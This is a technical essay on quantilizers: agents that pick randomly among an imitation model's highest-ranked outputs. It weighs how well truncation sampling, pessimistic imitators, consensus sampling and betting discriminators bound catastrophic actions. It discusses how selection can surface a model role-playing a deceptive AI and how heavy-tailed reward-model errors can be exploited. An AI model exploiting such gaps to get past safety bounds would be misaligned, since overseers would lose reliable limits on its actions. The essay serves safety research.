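The results don't follow the theory closely. Of the three games, the quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there can only be harmful. Carey expected quantilization to do best in that game, but it did best in Hopper. Lowering q at least raised the score on the measure the agents were given in Mountain Car and Hopper, but there was no clear trend in Video Pinball.

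Too little data may explain some of this. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer learns from about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on only four games of pinball is likely to play badly, even if the people recorded played well.

The design also avoided the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe. Carey ranked the human recordings before training the network, so the score never selected among the network's own errors, as it would if a quantilizer sampled from a language model and then ranked the samples. But Carey's approach requires many human examples of the task, and strict selection leaves few of them to learn from. The trained network can also still make new errors. In Hopper, it used the average predicted movement of each joint, which may be a movement that no player made.

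### What is in the tail?

The danger of searching an imitator's tail depends on what the tail contains. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a quantilizer that prompts a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person, draws many answers and returns the best one. The post distinguishes two dangers of drawing more answers. The model may write as a person more capable than anyone alive, whose plans could do more damage even if that person means well. It may also write as something that isn't human, such as the deceptive AI mentioned earlier.

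The author also doubts that the benefit justifies the extra computation. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers takes 1,000 times as much computation as writing one, and provides only about 10 bits of selection. A larger model might be a better use of the same money.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't imitate at all, not to make imitators safer. The claim covered cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require very strict selection. The commenter expected the trade-off between selection and safety to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe from the start.

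Both views can be right for different values of q. Suppose that the model plays a deceptive AI in one answer in a million, and that those answers always rank first. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer returns one of them at most once in ten thousand times. With q at one in a million, it returns only those answers. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strict the selection must be to get useful work, and partly about how often the model plays such characters. The measurements of garbled sentences and repeated syllables described earlier don't show how often it does, since the researchers weren't looking for characters.

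A perfect model of all human writing would sometimes produce a deceptive character, because people write fiction about scheming machines. Such a character counts as off-support mass only if D describes what real people would do when given the task. A prompt that asks for an extremely capable expert also selects among the model's outputs before the quantilizer does, which is why RyanCarey considered the guarantees for prompted models very weak.

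Another commenter on the post proposed gradually raising performance by feeding the model's own outputs back into its training, so that its imitation of a fairly good biologist improves over time. The post's author thought this was better than asking directly for a superhuman answer, but not very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a dangerous model. The effect of selection also compounds. If each round keeps the best tenth of the outputs and trains on them, ten rounds could make an action ten billion times as likely as at the start.

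A different problem arises when the imitator models one person in one situation. The person's choice may be so predictable that an excellent model gives it nearly all the probability, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A weaker model has a larger tail, but that tail reflects the learning algorithm more than the person. For example, suppose a person takes the usual action 99.99 percent of the time and the model gives that action a probability of 99 percent. The model's tail then holds 1 percent of the probability, and 99 percent of that tail is error. If every action in the tail outranks the usual one, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples only from the tail, so about 99 percent of its choices come from the model's mistakes.

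One remedy is to vary the circumstances and combine the predictions. The person might see the options in a different order, feel slightly warmer, or have just thought of a random word. Many of the plans people don't follow never occurred to them, and small changes like these could bring some of them to mind. But the changes can also make decisions worse. For example, someone who feels warmer might leave behind a jacket they will need.

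Variation makes more of the tail human but doesn't remove the errors. If it raised the share of unusual choices to 20 percent while the model's errors stayed at about 1 percent, errors would make up only about 5 percent of the tail. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still choose only errors if they all ranked first. With q = 0.1, errors could make up at most a tenth of its choices.

### When the error is in the score

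A tail of rare actions is different from a tail of extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors in the utility function, and these can defeat an optimizer even if the base distribution is perfect. They write the score as

U = V + X

where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws have this property, and bell curves don't.

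When the score is heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small. Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability t⁻³. If the agent scores above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases, those cases add at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. It can also add 10 by scoring above a million in one case in 100,000, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. In all other cases it behaves like the base policy, so its average true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

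They also studied an agent that samples from the base policy but keeps only actions that score above a threshold. A quantilizer does the same thing, with q as the probability that a sampled action passes the threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the selected actions returns to that of the base policy.

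To see why, suppose that true utility follows a standard bell curve and the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³. The error exceeds 20 about once in 8,000 cases, while true utility exceeds 20 with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. Almost every action that scores above 20 is therefore an ordinary action with a large error. By contrast, if errors are independent and have tails lighter than any exponential, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility rises without limit as the threshold rises.

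If a quantilizer samples from the true human distribution, heavy-tailed error removes the benefit of strict selection but doesn't break the bound on harm, which holds for any utility function. Cohen and colleagues describe a problem in the imitator, which can occur even if the agent computes its reward exactly as designed. A quantilizer built from a learned imitator and a learned score may have both problems, since the most overrated answers may also be ones that people would never give.

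Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, to also score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

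They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. A KL limit works well against an error that improbable, and so would a quantilizer with any practical value of q.

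The light tails are reassuring about those two models, but less so about reward models in general. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and they expect errors in practice to depend on true utility, in which case even light-tailed errors can remove the benefit of strict selection. They also warn that some true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as a trading agent's profits. Capping that reward to remove the tail would leave the agent with no incentive to keep a huge loss from getting bigger.

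## Can truncation or a more cautious imitator restore the bound?

Truncation restores the quantilizer's bound only for catastrophes that need a token people would never use. It can't reliably remove a harmful plan made of ordinary tokens, and it can make such a plan much more likely. In theory, an imitator that deliberately underestimates probabilities and asks a person for help the rest of the time would restore the bound, but nobody has found a practical way to build one for language.

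### The best case for truncation

Suppose every catastrophic action contains at least one token that people would never use at that point, and the truncation rule removes all such tokens. The truncated model then gives every catastrophe a probability of zero. A quantilizer multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q, so the probability of a catastrophe stays zero however strict the selection is. An agent trained by reinforcement learning couldn't cause a catastrophe either if its KL divergence from the truncated model is finite.

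But this covers only catastrophes that people never cause. If traders crash the market once in a million decisions, every token in the plan that causes the crash is one that people sometimes use. A rule that kept exactly the tokens people use would keep that plan, and the quantilizer's bound is meant for this kind of rare human disaster.

A plan can be rare even if none of its tokens are. A specific sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, yet the usual truncation settings would keep every token in it. A series of sell orders could crash the market even if each order looks routine.

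Thresholds also miss the most serious overestimates. If a model gives a sequence a probability of 0.001, every token in it has a probability of at least 0.001, because a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0009 will therefore keep the sequence, even if people would write it one time in a billion. The guarantee that Finlayson and colleagues proved doesn't limit the density ratio, so it doesn't help here.

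### What rescaling does to the plans that survive

At each step, truncation hands the probability it removes to the tokens it keeps. Over a whole sequence, these increases multiply:

P_A(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁ … xₙ) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, study this effect. The following factors are illustrative calculations that assume the same retained mass at every step, not measurements from a model:

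| Retained mass at each step | Increase over 100 tokens | Increase over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.99 | 2.7 times | 23,000 times |
| 0.95 | 169 times | 2 × 10²² times |

(No sequence can end up with a probability above one, so only a sequence that starts out extremely improbable can rise by the last factor.)

Truncation can break the bound even if the imitator is perfect. Suppose that a trader who has begun a dangerous plan has a 5 percent chance of stopping at each of its 100 steps. Only one attempt in 169 reaches the end. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 and min-p with a base of 0.1 would both remove "stop" at every step, because it is the rare choice, even though it is also the cautious one. Every attempt would then reach the end, although the untruncated model matched the trader's behavior exactly.

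Epsilon sampling would keep "stop" in this example, but it would remove a cautious choice that people make one time in 2,000. Truncation may be especially likely to remove human caution when it takes the form of an unusual remark or a sudden change of course.

Khanbayov and Kurban observe that, in practice, the retained mass Z is near one and varies with context from step to step. Nucleus sampling keeps Z at or above p, so with p = 0.95 it can make a 100-token plan at most 169 times more likely. Top-k sets no such minimum. In the earlier flat distribution, top-k with k = 3 retained only 0.0285 of the probability, and a plan that passes through two such steps becomes about 1,200 times more likely.

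For a quantilizer that draws from the truncated model, the cap on a surviving action becomes

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / (q × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

If the untruncated model correctly gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, and q is 0.01, the cap is one in ten thousand. A further factor of 169 raises the cap to 1.7 percent.

Whether truncation makes catastrophes as a group more likely depends on how many of their possible wordings survive it. If Z is 0.95 at every token, only 0.6 percent of the model's probability over 100-token texts survives. If the wordings of catastrophic plans survive at the same rate as other texts, renormalization offsets the loss and the plans' total probability doesn't change. It rises if their wordings survive more often, as they might for a plan written in short, standard commands.

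### Cutting whole sequences instead of tokens

Rescaling only once would avoid the uneven increases. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary truncation with a version that removes the same sequences but divides the probabilities of all the remaining sequences by their sum, so they keep the proportions they had under the model.

Ordinary truncation can change those proportions enough to reverse the order of two plans. Suppose one plan has a probability of 0.03 and the rule removes nothing at any of its steps, while another has a probability of 0.02 and passes through a single step where Z is 0.5. Dividing by Z doubles the second plan's probability to 0.04, making it more likely than the first. Gareev and colleagues prove that for some models, the KL divergence between the two versions grows in proportion to the length of the text.

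They tested both versions on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They could not sample directly from the whole-sequence version, because its divisor is a sum over every possible text, so they drew sequences by ordinary truncation and accepted or rejected each one by a rule that gradually restores the right proportions. For most settings, the whole-sequence version produced worse text. With nucleus sampling at 0.95 on the largest model, its Mauve score, which measures similarity to human text, was 0.17, compared with 0.49 for ordinary truncation. The whole-sequence version favoured short texts and repetitive loops, which have high probabilities under the model. Ordinary truncation raises the probability of a loop less than that of other texts, because the next token in a loop is nearly certain and Z is close to one.

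The whole-sequence version adds little safety either. If Z is 0.95 at every step, the surviving sequences still become 169 times likelier. This version only ensures that a harmful plan's probability doesn't increase by more than a harmless one's.

A more direct approach would remove every sequence whose total probability falls below a threshold. This could eliminate a rare plan made of common tokens, but nearly every long text is extremely improbable, so a threshold on exact wording would remove good plans along with bad ones. A threshold makes more sense for a short list of actions or for plans grouped by meaning. Even then, it misses the most important errors, which occur when the model overestimates the probability of a catastrophe. A threshold of one in ten thousand removes a catastrophe if the model correctly assigns it a probability of one in a million, but keeps it if the model mistakenly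 assigns it one in a thousand.

### Cutting the highest-utility actions

Truncation removes low-probability actions. A separate proposal is to remove the actions with the highest utility. People discussing quantilizers online often ask why the agent should keep its highest-ranked actions, since that is where a maximiser goes wrong.

Suppose a trader has 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which crashes the market. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten. A modified agent skips the first plan and picks at random from the next ten. The modification lowers the probability of a crash from 10 percent to zero if the crashing plan ranks first, but raises it from zero to 10 percent if that plan ranks eleventh.

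Both agents make any action at most 100 times more likely than the base distribution does, so they have the same bound on harm. In the worst case, the actions an agent favours are the ones with hidden harm, so skipping the top-ranked actions reduces utility without improving the bound.

Knowing that the utility function becomes less reliable at high scores can help. Suppose the true value of an action with score U could be as much as U²/100 below U. An action that scores 90 is guaranteed a true value of at least 9, while one that scores 50 is guaranteed at least 25. An agent that ranks actions by this guaranteed value will pass over the highest scores. Someone who knew the full distributions of true utility and error could work out which percentile is best on average and always choose it, without randomizing. But small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer a lot. And if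 every high-scoring action is harmful, no choice of percentile helps much, and the utility function needs to be replaced.

The same uncertainty arises when the error is in the imitator. In the earlier worst case, the model gave a catastrophe a probability of 0.00996 and the utility function ranked it first. Skipping the top 1 percent of the probability would remove the catastrophe. Skipping only the top 0.5 percent and sampling from the next 1 percent would still produce a catastrophe about half the time.

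### An imitator that underestimates

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that avoids overestimating the probabilities of actions by leaving some probability unassigned. The unassigned probability is the chance that it asks a person what to do.

Their imitator considers many models of the person, the demonstrator, and gives each a weight that it updates by Bayes' rule as it watches the demonstrator act. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those that remain plausible. A model stays in this top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an α of 0.15, the first two models stay in and the third drops out. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

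P_α(a) = min over models ν in the top set of ν(a)

chance of asking for help = 1 − Σ P_α(a)

Here is how it would combine two models of the trader that have equal weight:

| | Buy | Hold | Crash the market | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000001 | – |
| Average of the two | 0.550 | 0.449 | 0.0005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.500 | 0.399 | 0.000001 | 0.101 |

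If model 2 is correct, the average makes a crash 500 times too likely, while the pessimistic imitator gives it the correct probability. If model 1 is correct, the pessimistic imitator makes a crash 1,000 times too rare, which doesn't weaken the bound.

The guarantee requires that one of the models match the demonstrator exactly. If that model starts with weight w, and α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never leaves the top set. As long as it stays in, P_α(a) can't exceed D(a) for any action. The density ratio is then at most one, and the quantilizer's original cap returns:

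Q(a) ≤ P_α(a) / q ≤ D(a) / q

The quantilizer needs to treat "ask for help" as one of the possible actions, because rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one would bring back the problem with truncation. With q = 0.01, the actions the agent takes itself make a catastrophe at most 100 times as likely as it is for people. When the agent asks for help, the person's choice adds at most the usual human risk, which raises the limit to 101 times.

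The limit also holds for long plans, because a product of underestimates is still an underestimate. But if the models disagree enough that the imitator has a 5 percent chance of requesting help at each token, it completes a 100-token plan unaided only one time in 169. Truncation that removed the same 5 percent at each token made the surviving plans 169 times more likely.

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that an optimizer can exploit an ideal Bayesian imitator, recommend replacing it with the pessimistic version. They show that if the correct model is in the top set, any policy within a given KL limit of the pessimistic imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. The modified programs from their earlier proof add probability to the dangerous policy in an ordinary Bayesian average, but in the pessimistic imitator they can only lower the probabilities of other actions and so cause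 more requests for help.

### How often it would ask

The imitator asks less often as its models come to agree. If θ_t is the chance of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected value of Σ θ_t³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum of the cubed chances of asking is finite, the chance of asking must fall towards zero, but the total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

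The limit is very loose. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, it is about 500 billion, which would allow the imitator to ask at each of its first 500 billion steps. The paper calls the dependence on α unfortunate and leaves open whether a better limit is possible.

Results were much better in a toy simulation, where the demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their preferences. The imitator considered about half a million models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or about 4 percent of the times a client wanted a restaurant. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models gave a particular recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11, although the best-supported model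 gave 0.22.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the chance of a bad event over the imitator's whole lifetime, including the steps at which it asks for help. An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, but the threshold is extremely low. With the same two actions, w and α, and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the bound is useful only if the demonstrator's probability is below about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The simple cap on each action's probability is much more useful to a quantilizer that makes one decision at a time.

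The method needs a person on hand and a good choice of α. If α is too large, the correct model may drop out of the top set, and if it is too small, implausible models stay in and the imitator constantly asks for help. A good value depends on w, which nobody knows for a real person. The method also assumes that some model matches the person exactly. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic but suggests that a close approximation might be enough.

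Computation is the larger obstacle. The general form of the imitator has to weigh every program that could describe the demonstrator. Restricting it to programs that run quickly makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many programs. An ordinary language model is a single network, and we can't tell from its probabilities which other models would fit the same data. Cohen and colleagues say that a tractable approximation may need new ideas, and that no state-of-the-art language model is trained this way.

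### Ensembles and consensus sampling

One approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. For each catastrophe, only one network has to avoid overestimating the probability, and nobody needs to know which one. But networks trained on similar data with the same loss may overestimate the same catastrophes. If they all give a catastrophe at least one chance in a thousand, so does their minimum. Cohen and colleagues therefore hesitate to recommend ensembles for high-stakes uses without good reason to think the networks represent every important explanation of the data.

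Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, turned a similar idea into a practical algorithm. It uses k models, of which at least s should be safe. In each round, it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the sampler has accepted no answer after R rounds, it abstains. For any set of harmful answers, its chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

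Suppose two models give a catastrophe one chance in a million and a third gives it one in a hundred. Picking a model at random would cause the catastrophe about once in 300 answers. With s = 2 and R = 4, consensus sampling causes it at most four times in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could use consensus sampling's output as its base distribution, with abstention as a possible action, and would then cause the catastrophe at most four times in ten thousand. Consensus sampling protects against errors in a minority of the models, but if the safest models all overestimate the catastrophe's probability, the bound is higher too.

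The drawback is that the algorithm can abstain. Suppose two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, where overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. The algorithm then abstains after R rounds with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the limit on risk by 44. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. They expect the method to work better for short, constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

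The main test of consensus sampling used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and separately trained language models would be a much harder case.

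*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it abstains less. One version keeps the rejected answers and, if every round fails, flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of them, chosen according to its probability under the models. The original limit on risk can then fail. Suppose there are three models, s = 2 and a single round, and one model always produces a catastrophe while the others never do. The algorithm draws the catastrophe a third of the time, rejects it, and then returns it in half of those cases. More rounds make this less likely, because safe candidates usually have a higher probability under the models than the harmful one.

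### A discriminator that bets

The other approach compares the agent with people directly. A second system, the discriminator, sees an action and may bet that the AI produced it. It can stake any amount b(a) from 0 to 1. It wins the stake if it is right, and loses t times the stake if a person produced the action. If half the actions come from each source, its expected profit is proportional to

Σ Q(a) b(a) − t × Σ D(a) b(a)

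If no betting strategy makes a profit, then Q(a) is at most t × D(a) for every action, since otherwise the discriminator could profit by betting on that action alone. With t = 1/q, this is the quantilizer's cap, applied to the human distribution itself instead of a model of it. An agent that maximizes utility while leaving no profitable bet is therefore a quantilizer over the human distribution, and nobody has to estimate D(a) for each action.

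A real discriminator can use only the betting strategies it can learn, so the cap covers only the differences it can detect. Suppose q is 0.01 and the agent crashes the market in 1 percent of its decisions. A bet on crashes is profitable if people cause them less than once in ten thousand decisions. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 human decisions without a crash to show that people cause them this rarely. The discriminator also has to detect that the agent's plans lead to crashes, which is difficult if each order looks routine.

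Developers could use a classifier in the same way to check the imitator before any selection takes place. If it trains on equal numbers of samples from the model and from people, the best possible classifier reveals the density ratio:

P(a) / D(a) = c(a) / (1 − c(a))

c(a) is the estimated probability that the model produced a. This method finds actions whose probability the model overestimates more easily than log loss does, because half the samples come from the model. If the model gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand and people cause it once in a million decisions, a million samples from each would contain about 1,000 catastrophes from the model and one from people.

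A sampler could then accept each of the model's actions with probability min(1, D(a)/P(a)) and ask for help otherwise. It would produce each action with probability min(P(a), D(a)), which never exceeds the human rate. It would ask for help on a share of actions equal to the total variation distance between P and D, which could be close to one for long texts. Simple classifiers already distinguish most machine text from human text by how predictable and varied it is, so an accurate classifier might reject nearly everything the model writes because of harmless differences in style.
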